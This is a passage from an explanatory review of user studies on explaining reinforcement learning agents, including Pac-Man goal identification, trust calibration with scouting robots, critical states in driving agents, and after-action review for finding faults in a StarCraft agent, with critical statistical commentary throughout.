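Guessing on 400 four-option questions gives 100 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7. In 95% of cases the total would fall between 83 and 117 (20.8% to 29.2%). The scores for the video and the forecast are clearly above that range. Those for the next-action sentence and the saliency map are within it, and the map's results are almost exactly what 100 people choosing at random would produce.

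Each person gave four of the 400 answers, so the answers aren't fully independent. In the published counts, people's scores for the videos varied about a third more than they would if the answers were independent, which widens the 95% confidence interval to roughly 47% to 59%. The other three methods show no clear sign of extra variation. The videos still have a clear lead over the other methods when the extra variation is taken into account.

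The answers were also all based on the same 20 screens and four agents. Each goal had only one agent, so a quirk in how the survival agent played could have affected every answer about survival. Fixing this would require more agents for each goal rather than more participants.

### What people mistook for what

The overall figures hide large differences between goals. This table gives the number of right answers out of about 100 for each combination:

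| Goal | Video | Forecast | Next action | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. When the agent in the video was after dots, slightly more people (46) said it was after energy pills and ghosts than gave the right answer. An agent clearing a corridor of dots eats any pill in its way, and a short clip doesn't show whether it was after the dots or the pill. The video also led 28 people to mistake the agent whose goal was to lose a life for one hunting ghosts, since both head towards ghosts.

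The forecast did well only for the agent trying to lose a life. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could name it, and about half did. When the agent had one of the other three goals, people chose the negative one in only 24 of 299 answers, but they seem to have had trouble telling the three positive goals apart. Of the other 275 answers, which all named a goal with positive rewards, 89 (32%) were right, about what someone would score by ruling out the negative goal and guessing among the other three.

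In principle, the charts could have separated the dot eater, the pill eater and the survivor. Over 40 steps, the dot eater should expect 13 to 20 rewards and the pill eater one or two, while the survivor should expect half a point at every step. But the charts may have looked more alike than this, because an agent that can't predict exactly when a reward will arrive spreads it over several neighbouring steps in its forecast, as the 2024 paper shows for Space Invaders. A dot every two or three steps then becomes a steady 0.33 to 0.5 per step, close to the survivor's 0.5. This would fit the most common error with the forecasts, mistaking the survivor for a dot eater (42 answers, against 27 correct ones). Many people were also lost, including one who wrote, "Hadn't got a clue how to read the charts".

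The 46 right answers for survival with the next-action sentence mostly reflect a preference for that answer. People chose "survive" 144 times with this method and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times, although both were correct equally often. This preference raises the score for survival and lowers it for the other goals. Towers also found that on nine of the 20 screens at least two agents would make the same move. On five of those, the two were the dot eater and the survivor, so people could not tell them apart from the next-action sentence.

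For the saliency maps, Towers and colleagues report something more interesting than failure. The most popular answer was wrong for every goal:

| True goal | Most popular answer | Times chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts | 30 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive | 33 | 21 |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts | 33 | 27 |
| Lose a life | Eat dots | 37 | 16 |

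They conclude that the maps consistently led people to name particular wrong goals because people and the network disagreed about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. That explanation is plausible. One participant couldn't tell whether the map marked items or places to escape to.

The evidence for it here is thin, though. If everyone guessed, the most popular answer would be wrong for a given goal about three times in four, and wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time. A chi-squared test on the full table of answers, which checks whether people's choices depended on the true goal, gives a p-value of about 0.2. The same test gives about 0.18 for the next-action sentence. The answers for the agent trying to lose a life are the most suggestive, but overall the data fit the maps being uninformative about as well as they fit the maps being misleading.

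### Confidence and ratings

After each answer, participants rated how confident they were in it on a five-point scale. At the end of each method they rated it as a whole, including how easy it made the task and how well it helped them understand the agent's goal:

| Explanation | "Confident" or "very confident" answers | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of "very confident" answers | Ease (out of 5) | Understanding (out of 5) |
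|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 60.3% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast | 45% | 37% | 35.5% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 20.8% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Map | 47% | 24% | 24.4% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the next-action sentence, people felt confident about more than half of their answers, but little more than a quarter of those were right. Of the 48 answers they were very confident about, ten were correct, when guessing would give 12. For this method, it's safer to say that confidence didn't predict accuracy. Towers and colleagues see a negative relationship between the two, but it relies heavily on nine "very unconfident" answers, five of which happened to be right.

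With the video, more confident answers were generally more accurate. Accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, though four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right. People may be able to judge their own answers only when an explanation gives them useful information. Across the 100 participants, a participant's average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.16, not significant).

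Participants rated the most accurate method highest, but their ratings of the other methods did not match accuracy. The forecast was the second most accurate method but came last on every rating. The next-action sentence was rated within 0.06 points of the video for understanding, though it was little more than half as accurate. Participants probably rated it well because "move left" was easy to follow, although they were asked about the agent's goal.

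Within the forecast, people who rated their understanding higher may even have been less accurate. The 32 people who said they had understood little or nothing were right 42% of the time, while the 40 who said they had mostly or completely understood were right 32% of the time. The difference could be chance (p is about 0.07 if the answers are independent), but there is no sign that the people who felt they understood the charts actually did.

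*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* and *GANterfactual-RL* agree that ratings are a poor guide to how much an explanation helped. Towers and colleagues make the broader claim that both studies found the same combination of poor performance and high confidence, but the results don't support it. In the first study, reward bars did help people judge what an agent prioritised. In the second, the people who learned most from counterfactual images were less satisfied than the control group.

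### How much the poor scores prove

Low scores could come from the survey as well as the explanations, and the researchers name several possible causes. Some participants found the instructions confusing. Several complained that the next-action sentence had Pac-Man moving into a wall, which is a valid action for the agent but looks like an error to anyone who hasn't been warned. Better descriptions, tested on a few people first, might raise the scores, especially for the forecast. A study with those descriptions would test the forecast's potential fairly, but the low score still shows how it performs when ordinary users get a chart and a paragraph of instructions.

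Four questions per method are also too few to tell which individuals understood an explanation. Someone who got two right may have understood half of what they saw or guessed luckily. The researchers would ask more questions next time, which would probably add little time, since people took over 30 seconds on the first question but about 15 on the last. Accuracy stayed flat over the 16 questions (31.7% on the first and 30.7% on the last), so neither practice nor fatigue seems to have made much difference.

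The survey tested comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later. The researchers dismiss the correlation between time spent and accuracy (0.325) as weak, but with 100 people it has a p-value of about 0.001, and nearly everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the questions scored above 35%. Some participants may well have clicked through without reading. But careless answers pull every method's accuracy towards 25%, so they can't explain why the map did no better than guessing. If a fifth of the answers had been random, accuracy on the rest would be 60% for the video, 37% for the forecast, 30% for the next-action sentence and 22% for the map.

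The agents also sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals. One participant asked about the videos, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" An agent that plays badly can behave the same way as one whose goal is to lose, which probably led some participants who watched the videos to name the wrong goal. Real debugging has the same difficulty, because people usually examine an agent when they suspect something is wrong with it.

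Another limit is that the ranking applies only to this task, not to explanations in general. The sentence about the next action was never meant to reveal a goal, and Towers included it as a baseline. People shown it would score 100% in a test of predicting the next move, because it gives the answer. SARFA also explains single moves. Both methods that beat guessing show something of the future, and Towers helped to develop both. The task is still reasonable, since an engineer may well need to know what an agent is working towards.

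It is also debatable how much the winning method explains, because the video shows the agent's behaviour without the reasons for any move. The study had no group that just watched the agent continue playing from the screen in question. Where a simulator is available, such a clip might work at least as well, because it would show the agent's response to the actual situation instead of a similar one.

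## Whether explanations calibrate trust or inflate it

In the goal-identification study, people were often confident in wrong answers. People can be just as wrong about how far to trust an agent, and an explanation can reduce or increase that error.

### Three things studies call trust

Many studies ask people to rate how much they trust an agent, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Others record a choice, such as which of two agents someone would use, whether they follow an agent's advice, or whether they take over the controls. Compliance is the share of an agent's advice that people follow. High ratings or high compliance don't show that the agent deserves trust. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to check whether people rely on the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong.

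In this invented example, a robot gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and people either follow each one or do the opposite:

| | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Compliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 62% |
| Explanation A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 74% |
| Explanation B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92% |

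If explanation A makes people follow all advice more readily, while explanation B helps them tell good advice from bad, a study that measures only compliance would favour A. People shown A would also make more right decisions whenever most of the advice is correct, because they follow more of it, so that increase wouldn't show better judgement.

Compliance C and the share of right decisions D both count the correct advice that people follow. C also includes the incorrect advice they follow, and D the incorrect advice they reject. If e is the share of advice that is incorrect, the two rates are:

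correct advice followed = (C + D − e) / (2 − 2e)

incorrect advice followed = ½ + (C − D) / 2e

For explanation B, C is 0.80, D is 0.92 and e is 0.20, which gives 0.95 and 0.20, as in the table.

People's early behaviour predicts their later compliance better than general questionnaires about trust do. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed three data sets from experiments with simulated robots. Whether people followed the robot's first recommendation helped predict their later compliance in all three. A 12-item survey of their general disposition to trust did not predict compliance in two of them. In the third, compliance was about 5 percentage points lower for each additional point on the survey.

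### A robot that scouts buildings

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured ratings, compliance and correct decisions in the same experiment. Their robot planned from a model the researchers had given it, rather than learning by reinforcement. The model, a partially observable Markov decision process, specified the possible dangers, how reliably each sensor detected them and how bad each outcome was. The robot estimated the probability of danger from its sensor readings, then chose the recommendation with the highest expected reward.

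Participants went on three simulated missions, each with eight buildings to search. The robot entered each building first and checked it with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It then reported that the building was safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took time to put on and take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start again.

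One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe. Wang and colleagues gave its error rate as 16.7%. Each version gave one of three kinds of message: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a confidence level (such as 78%), or the recommendation with what each sensor had detected. After exclusions, 140 participants remained, each of whom worked with a single version of the robot. The trust score is the participants' average rating of the robot's ability.

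| Robot | Explanation | Trust (1–7) | Compliance | Right decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Reliable | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Reliable | Observations | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

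Both explanations significantly increased trust, correct decisions and successful missions, but not compliance, when the robot was faulty. They made no significant difference to any of these measures when it was reliable.

Judging by the ratings alone, the explanations inflated trust. Without explanations, people rated the reliable robot about two points higher than the faulty one. With explanations that gave confidence levels, the gap was only 0.03 points, although the faulty robot still had a broken camera.

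The decisions suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues don't report how often people followed correct and incorrect advice separately, but the formulas above give an estimate for the faulty robot:

| Explanation | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Observations | 91% | 34% |

These figures are approximate, because people who died and started again may have received a different mix of advice. The general pattern is less sensitive to the exact error rate. People must have followed more than half of the incorrect advice if compliance is higher than the share of right decisions, and less than half if it is lower. The explanations therefore worked like B in the invented example. Compliance doesn't show this because it combines correct and incorrect advice.

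Participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice because the explanations changed when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the robot's confidence fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned a rule such as ignoring any assessment below 75% confidence. Those who saw the robot's observations could notice that the sensor readings conflicted and put on protective gear to be safe.

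### Why people trusted the faulty robot

Wang and colleagues think the explanations may have raised trust in the faulty robot by making it more useful. That is reasonable, since people who saw its confidence levels did about as well as people who worked with the reliable robot. But those who saw the confidence levels also thought they understood the robot's decision-making much better than people who saw no explanation (5.51 against 3.66 out of 7), even though a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its decision or that its camera needed repair.

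Successful missions may also have made people rate the robot more generously. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, studied this with data from a version of the experiment with eight robots. The sensor readings followed a script, so people with the same robot received the same advice, and their results differed only because of their own decisions. Among 199 participants, those who made more right decisions rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity, after controlling for the type of robot and for compliance. The estimated difference between getting every decision wrong and every one right was 3.0 points for benevolence and 1.9 for integrity on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the robot's ability were not significantly related to the number of right decisions, but only 78 people had completed those ratings.

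Gurney and colleagues interpret this as a bias in which people credit the robot for their own good decisions. Alternatively, people who like a robot might pay closer attention to its messages and therefore decide better. In either case, ratings collected after a mission are hard to interpret as judgements of the robot alone. In the 2016 experiment, explanations nearly doubled the success rate with the faulty robot, which could account for some of the extra trust.

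### A robot that learns during the mission

Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, tested a robot that used reinforcement learning during a single mission with 45 locations to learn how accurate its sensors were. The robot represented its current policy as a decision tree. It explained each decision using the path through the tree, and explained what it had learned using the changes in the tree after an update. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations of decisions, and a third saw explanations of both decisions and learning.

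Gurney and colleagues report that the third group complied significantly more often than either of the others and also made significantly more correct decisions. The higher compliance seemed to come from people following advice to go in without protective gear. This advice requires the most trust, because following it can be fatal if the robot is wrong, while ignoring it only takes extra time.

The results are encouraging, but their summary doesn't give each group's averages, so readers can't estimate how often people followed incorrect advice. Both measures could have risen because people followed more advice, whether or not it was correct, as with explanation A. Across the whole experiment, people made the right decision at about 29 of the 45 locations.

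The learning explanations contained information that could help people reject bad advice. In one example, the robot reported that its estimate had been wrong and that it had updated its model, but would still give the same recommendation for the same readings. Someone who read this would know to be wary of those readings next time.

### Showing people the critical states

The reconnaissance robots explained each recommendation as they made it. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead showed people examples of an agent's behaviour in advance, to help them decide whether to use it and when to take over. The examples came from critical states, where acting at random would be much worse than choosing the best action:

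max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and average are over all actions, and t is a threshold. With Q-values of 20, 15 and 12, the difference is 20 − 15.7, or about 4.3, whereas HIGHLIGHTS would subtract the lowest value and get 8.

A second version needs only the policy. It selects states where the policy's entropy is low, meaning the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if the agent is less decisive when the choice doesn't matter, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards random behaviour as well as good results. They found the Q-value version more reliable.

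A person who knows the task can compare the states the agent treats as critical with the ones they consider critical themselves. Suppose a self-driving car treats a red light as critical but not a jaywalking pedestrian. The person might refuse to use the car, or use it and take over whenever a pedestrian steps into the road.

Huang and colleagues first tested whether people would notice such problems. They divided 72 people into six groups and showed five of the groups hand-picked critical states from the game Pong. One group saw a correct set, one saw a set with a wrong action, and the others saw sets with a missing critical state or an unnecessary one. The sixth group was told only that the agent won 95% of the time. People who saw the wrong action trusted the agent less than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001), but a missing or unnecessary state didn't significantly lower trust.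 People in those groups were somewhat more inclined to take control in critical states, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who had seen the agent handle both kinds of critical state correctly still wanted to take over in such a state.

The main experiment used two driving agents, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less-trained agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. The researchers ran each agent for 10,000 steps, sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten groups of similar states, and showed people the most critical state from each group.

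Sixty people saw two driving agents, one better trained than the other. One group saw the agents in critical states, another saw them in random states, and a third watched a one-minute video of each. The critical-states group tended to trust the better-trained agent more, but the difference was not significant. All three groups then rated how likely they would be to take control from each agent in seven critical driving situations. The critical-states group gave significantly higher ratings for the less-trained agent (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not rate the agents significantly differently.

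This is evidence that the critical states helped people distinguish between the agents, but they didn't make people trust the worse agent less in absolute terms. People who had seen critical states were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either agent. Their trust in both agents rose, but more for the better one.

The statistical evidence is also less certain than the p-values suggest. The key test, which compares how much each group distinguished between the agents, uses 777 degrees of freedom, although only 60 people took part. It accounts for some people being quicker to take over in general, but not for differences in how strongly they react to a worse agent. The analysis also combines all seven situations, so it doesn't show whether people wanted to take over specifically where the less-trained agent fails.

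### Higher trust without better judgement

Some explanations raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. The robot's reasons had this effect on AI students in the study set on another planet, as did the alternative actions in the motorway crash study. Explanations that people find easy to use may be less informative. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people found explanations in ordinary language significantly more usable, but they predicted a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour better with a decision tree.

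Calling a trust rating "calibration" can hide this problem. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a Ms. Pac-Man agent. They describe a "Trust Calibration Task" in which people watch clips of the agent and of the tree playing, then rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. But the results they report come from a simpler study, in which fifty people worked out which action the tree would choose in four game states, then gave one overall rating of their trust in the tree.

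Neither version measures calibration. An average rating of 4 could be too high or too low, depending on how often the tree is right, and the study didn't vary the tree's accuracy or include a question about which decisions people would rely on. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing the tree raised or lowered trust.

The comprehension score has a similar limitation, because Qian and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. People could therefore get full marks even where the tree and the agent disagree. The tree also uses 16 numbered features with no stated meaning, so people can't judge whether a decision makes sense in the game. It isn't clear that participants saw the published tree, because its worked example checks features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less, while the four questions give values for features 2,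 4 and 12, some above 20,000.

### When explanations can calibrate trust

An explanation can help people reject bad advice only if it looks different when the advice is bad. The scout's confidence level met this condition because it fell when the sensors disagreed. The Frogger rationales and the causal explanations in StarCraft could justify a bad action as easily as a good one. Explanations like these may raise or lower trust in general, but they give people little help in deciding which actions to trust.

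People also have to recognise the difference. The unlabelled Q-values on the number robot's display changed with the situation, but most people couldn't interpret them. In the Pong experiment, a wrong action was easy to spot, but the absence of a critical state was not. Highlighting a conflict between two sensors would probably be more useful than expecting people to find it in a list of readings, although Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches.

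A confidence level helped people at least as much as the sensor readings did, even though it reveals almost nothing about how the agent works. But it can only help them catch mistakes that make the agent less certain. The scout's confidence fell because its other sensors still worked. If the microphone had failed along with the camera, the robot could have reported with high confidence that a building full of gunmen was safe, and people who had learned to rely on high confidence would have been more likely to go in without protection. Wang and colleagues didn't test a robot with that kind of fault.

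## After-action review for judging a game-playing agent

In most of the studies so far, people received an explanation and had to work out how to use it themselves. A team at Oregon State University, which had earlier compared saliency maps and reward bars in the tank game, tried giving people a fixed procedure as well. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues look back on this change in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. The procedure adapts after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s.

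### From soldiers to agents

The Army used after-action review mainly to give soldiers feedback after training. A leader gathers data on the exercise, then opens the session by restating its objectives and what the commanders intended. The group discusses what happened, why, and how to improve, while the leader asks open questions to draw out different views. The session ends with a plan for future training.

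Hospitals, fire crews and transport services have adopted their own versions of after-action review. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. Those studies looked at people reviewing what people did, so they don't show that the method works for judging a machine.

*Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced AAR/AI, a version of the after-action review for AI. An Army review teaches a team to perform better, whereas in AAR/AI a single assessor judges an agent and decides when to rely on it. Soldiers can say what they were thinking, but the assessor needs an explanation of the agent's decision.

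### One decision, step by step

The researchers built a game called Tug of War inside StarCraft II. Two players fight in a top lane and a bottom lane, and each has a base in both. Each round, they buy buildings, each of which then produces one fighter per round. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

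The agent chooses a move by searching ahead. It considers its own most promising moves, the enemy's most promising replies and the state that would follow, then repeats this for one more round. A neural network estimates its chance of winning from each final state. The agent assumes that the enemy will pick the reply that is worst for the agent, so:

value of a move = lowest chance of winning over the enemy's replies

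The explanation is a diagram of part of this search tree. At the 22nd decision, it showed four possible moves, with estimated chances of winning of 16.2%, 11.2%, 8.0% and 7.9%. After the best move, the enemy's four replies would leave the agent with a 16.2%, 49.6%, 53.1% or 64.6% chance of winning, and the move's value is the lowest of these.

A review of this decision might go as follows. The percentages come from the agent's real diagram, and the assessor's answers are invented.

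1. **Define the rules.** A facilitator explains the game, the screen and how the review works.
2. **Explain the agent's objective.** It is trying to destroy an enemy base or, failing that, to keep its own bases healthier.
3. **Review what was supposed to happen.** Before watching the next round, the assessor says what they expect: "It should build banelings in the top lane, because the enemy has marines there."
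4. **Identify what happened.** The assessor watches the round and describes it: "It built marines in the bottom lane."
5. **Examine why it happened.** The assessor suggests a reason, then sees the diagram. It shows that the agent preferred this move by 5 percentage points, and which reply it expected from the enemy. The assessor can check whether the enemy made that reply.
6. **Formalise what the decision taught.** The assessor says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them and what they would change: "Not while the top lane is so weak. It should defend there first."
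7. **Formalise the overall lessons.** After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor sums up what went well and what didn't.

The order matters because the assessor commits to an expectation before seeing the result. Someone who expected banelings can't easily decide afterwards that marines were the obvious choice. Mai and colleagues also think that predicting a move prompts people to explain the agent to themselves, and self-explanation helps students learn in other settings.

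### What the structure changed

Mai and colleagues tried the process with 11 students who had taken no AI courses but knew strategy games. Each student worked one-on-one with a researcher for up to two hours, reviewing every third decision and the last one. The students also wrote down anything good, bad or interesting on index cards.

Most comments on the process were positive, and several students said that it kept their thinking organised or logical. Only one student said it didn't help, because they already understood the agent from experience with such games. The researchers also graded the students' remarks on a six-level scale from education research, which runs from remembering facts to creating a new point of view. All 11 students reached the fifth level, evaluation, and ten reached the sixth.

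These grades are weaker evidence than they seem. The process includes a direct question about whether people would let the agent decide for them, so anyone who answers and gives a reason is evaluating the agent. The claim that the process encouraged a variety of perspectives has the same weakness. Students mostly talked about what could happen when asked what should happen next (71 of 122 coded remarks), and about how to do things better when asked for changes (56 of 114). Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' wording may explain some of this pattern. The study had no group without the process, so it can't show what students would have said unprompted.

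Some students found the questions repetitive, and one felt they didn't need the cards because they could remember what had happened. Others wanted the diagram to show more moves, including bad ones, or asked where the probabilities came from. Some also read too much into the diagram. One was sure the agent had followed "a whole game plan from the beginning", although it looked only two rounds ahead. The review's structure didn't prevent this mistake, and asking "why" after every decision may even encourage it.

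The 2021 paper added a second study with 22 students, all of whom used after-action review. One group could explore the search tree on a computer. The other saw only the current state and the value of each possible move, which is all that an agent without a model of the game could show. Both groups watched the same agent make the same moves.

In their written answers, the tree group made 48 statements that clearly drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Nine of the 48 reported a bug or a confusing explanation, compared with four of the 20. All four objected to the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't spent all its resources. Some people with the tree also pointed out that a particular prediction was wrong, which the other group couldn't do because they saw no predictions.

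Ten of the 21 students with usable screen recordings saw only the part of the tree that was open at the start, because they never did more than move around it or zoom in. Dodge and colleagues say that their sample was too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, and that the task gave little evidence of whether people's mental models were accurate.

### Counting the faults people find

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the process against a control group, using an objective measure. They distinguish a failure, a visibly bad decision, from a fault, an error in the reasoning behind a decision. An agent can make a good move for a bad reason, so someone who looks only for failures would miss some faults.

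The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had taken no AI or machine learning classes. A coin flip assigned 33 to after-action review and 32 to the control condition. Everyone watched the same replay, predicted the agent's moves and saw the same search trees for two decisions. They had to mark and describe problems in the trees, which contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two immortals, although the enemy's only suitable building could produce just one. In another, a damaged base had regained health, which the rules don't allow.

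Participants earned one point for locating a fault and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. Finding the same fault twice earned nothing extra. The researchers calculated two scores for each person:

recall = points / (2 × number of faults)

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

For example, someone who files eight reports, fully identifies two faults and locates but doesn't describe a third has five points. Their recall is 5/20, or 0.25, and their precision is 5/16, or about 0.31. The group averages were:

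| Measure | With the process | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 | < 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 | 0.046 |

People who used the review process earned points equivalent to fully identifying 2.3 of the ten faults on average, compared with 0.8 for the others. This is a large difference in recall, at 1.12 standard deviations. It was significant both for faults in predicting the next state and for faults in estimating who would win. For each of the ten faults, more people found it in the group that used the process than in the other group.

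The evidence for better precision is weaker. The overall result only just reached significance, and neither type of fault showed a significant difference by itself. But people who file twice as many reports might also make more false ones, and there is no sign that they did. The number of reports also overstates the difference in problems noticed, because people using the process gave 70 entries, about two per person, a label such as "no problem".

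Khanna and colleagues write that people with the process were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. If 40% of one group and 10% of the other find a fault, the odds ratio is 6, but the first group is only four times as likely to find it. In this study, average recall was about three times as high with the process.

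AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) reports that DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the work, was impressed enough to pay for another year. The article also reports that participants found bugs with "greater consistency", but recall varied more between people who used the process (a standard deviation of 0.160, against 0.105 without it). Relative to the average, it varied less. Even with the process, most people missed most of the faults.

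### What else could explain the result

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with a process for using them. Their experiment supports this, but the process combined several things that could each have helped.

People who used the process spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = 0.025 and 0.013). The test results imply a gap of about 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations in time for each decision. If recall rises steadily with time, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the extra time would account for roughly 0.4 of the 1.12 standard deviation gap in recall. Time could therefore explain a fair part of the result but is unlikely to explain all of it. The process may work partly by keeping people at the task, in which case requiring them to spend at least half an hour on each decision might do some of the same good.

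The process also made people write more. After watching a move, they had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, while the control group only had to say what the agent had done. They answered the same three questions about every problem they reported and could label it. Putting a reason into words might help someone notice a contradiction, regardless of the order of the steps.

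The researchers suggest that labels helped, because people who did well with labels about AI, counting or the game tended to have higher total scores (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54). But points earned under those labels also seem to count towards the total, which alone would produce some correlation. People who understood the game better may also have written more informative labels.

People using the process also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting the next, while the control group could move around freely. This could matter a great deal when the faults are spread over a large diagram, because a person who wanders through it may never look at some of them. A checklist telling people to inspect every row might have worked just as well without any of the questions from after-action review. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the search order,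 so a comparison with such a checklist would be useful.

All ten faults occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine because pilot participants rarely noticed some of them. For one fault, they changed the predicted number of marines to 21 in a lane where the agent had only four marine-producing buildings. Both groups saw the same faults, so the exaggeration can't have created the difference between them by itself. It may have made the difference larger, since a systematic search is well suited to finding numbers that contradict each other.

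The exaggerations also made the diagrams less faithful. Participants watched a recorded game, so numbers the researchers changed afterwards can't have influenced the agent's moves. Participants were partly finding errors in an edited diagram, which is a reasonable test of how carefully they read it but a less direct test of whether they understood the agent. All the faults were also visible in the explanation, whereas people had to infer that the Space Invaders agent couldn't see its own ship. The study doesn't show whether the process would help people find flaws they have to infer.

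The researchers expected after-action review to increase workload, because Anderson and colleagues had found that the most effective explanation in the tank study, saliency maps combined with reward bars, placed a heavy mental load on people. None of the workload ratings differed significantly between people who used the process and people who didn't. But only 51 of the 65 participants completed the questionnaire, so a moderate increase is possible.

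### Does the procedure matter as much as the explanation?

The control group's low score is the best reason to give people a procedure for using an explanation. Its members had a detailed explanation, a tutorial of at least half an hour and experience of similar games, yet on average they found less than one of the ten faults. Recall was nearly three times as high in the group that used after-action review with the same explanation.

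The 2021 study varied the explanation while everyone used after-action review, and the 2022 study varied the review process while everyone had the same explanation. Because they measured different things, their effects can't be compared, and they don't show that the process matters as much as the explanation. An experiment could test this by giving four groups the explanation, the process, both or neither. The agent's faults would have to be visible in its play as well as in the diagram, so that people without the diagram could find them.

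Given this result, a poor score in another study may mean that people didn't know how to use an explanation, even if it contained useful information. When a study compares two explanations, the one that is easier to use without guidance has an advantage, and giving participants a fixed procedure might change which one scores higher.

### Ranking altered agents

A buyer choosing among several agents needs to know how they compare, as well as what faults any one of them has. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone shopping for a self-driving car whose first choice is too expensive, so they also need to know which is second or third best. The paper proposes a task in which people rank several agents, and a measure called explanation resolution. The "mutants" are agents that researchers deliberately alter so they can control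 how much the agents differ.

An alteration can be hard to detect because it doesn't change what the agent does. At the 22nd decision in Tug of War, for example, if an alteration lowered the value of the best move from 16.2% to 12%, the agent would still choose it, because the next best move was worth 11.2%. A person watching the game would see no difference, while someone comparing the two search trees could notice the lower number. If the value fell to 10%, the agent would choose a different move, and a viewer could also detect the change in the replay, but only if they saw that decision and knew which move was better.

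An explanation can thus show differences between agents that are not visible in their behaviour, but a diagram that rounds its numbers or includes only a few moves may omit those differences too. Agents that differ only slightly are the hardest to rank using an explanation, though ranking them wrongly may also matter least if they perform about equally well.

### Later uses

The Oregon State team also worked on agents too complex for a person to review one decision at a time. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extend AAR/AI with visual tools that help people without AI expertise analyse why an agent failed.

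The 2024 study *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with Inclusive Design Approaches* compared two versions of an explanation system using fault-finding, the same measure as the 2022 experiment. Thirty-four people used the original version, and 35 used one that AI practitioners had revised to work better for different kinds of users. Both groups watched two agents play a modified form of noughts and crosses, and the researchers examined how well participants could detect and specify flaws.

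*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) moves the method closer to its military origins by having the person review a mission they carried out with the agent. The tool plays synchronised videos from both points of view, and a language model answers questions about what happened. In one example, the agent keeps chopping wood after its human partner has collected enough to build a house, and the person asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in at the time.

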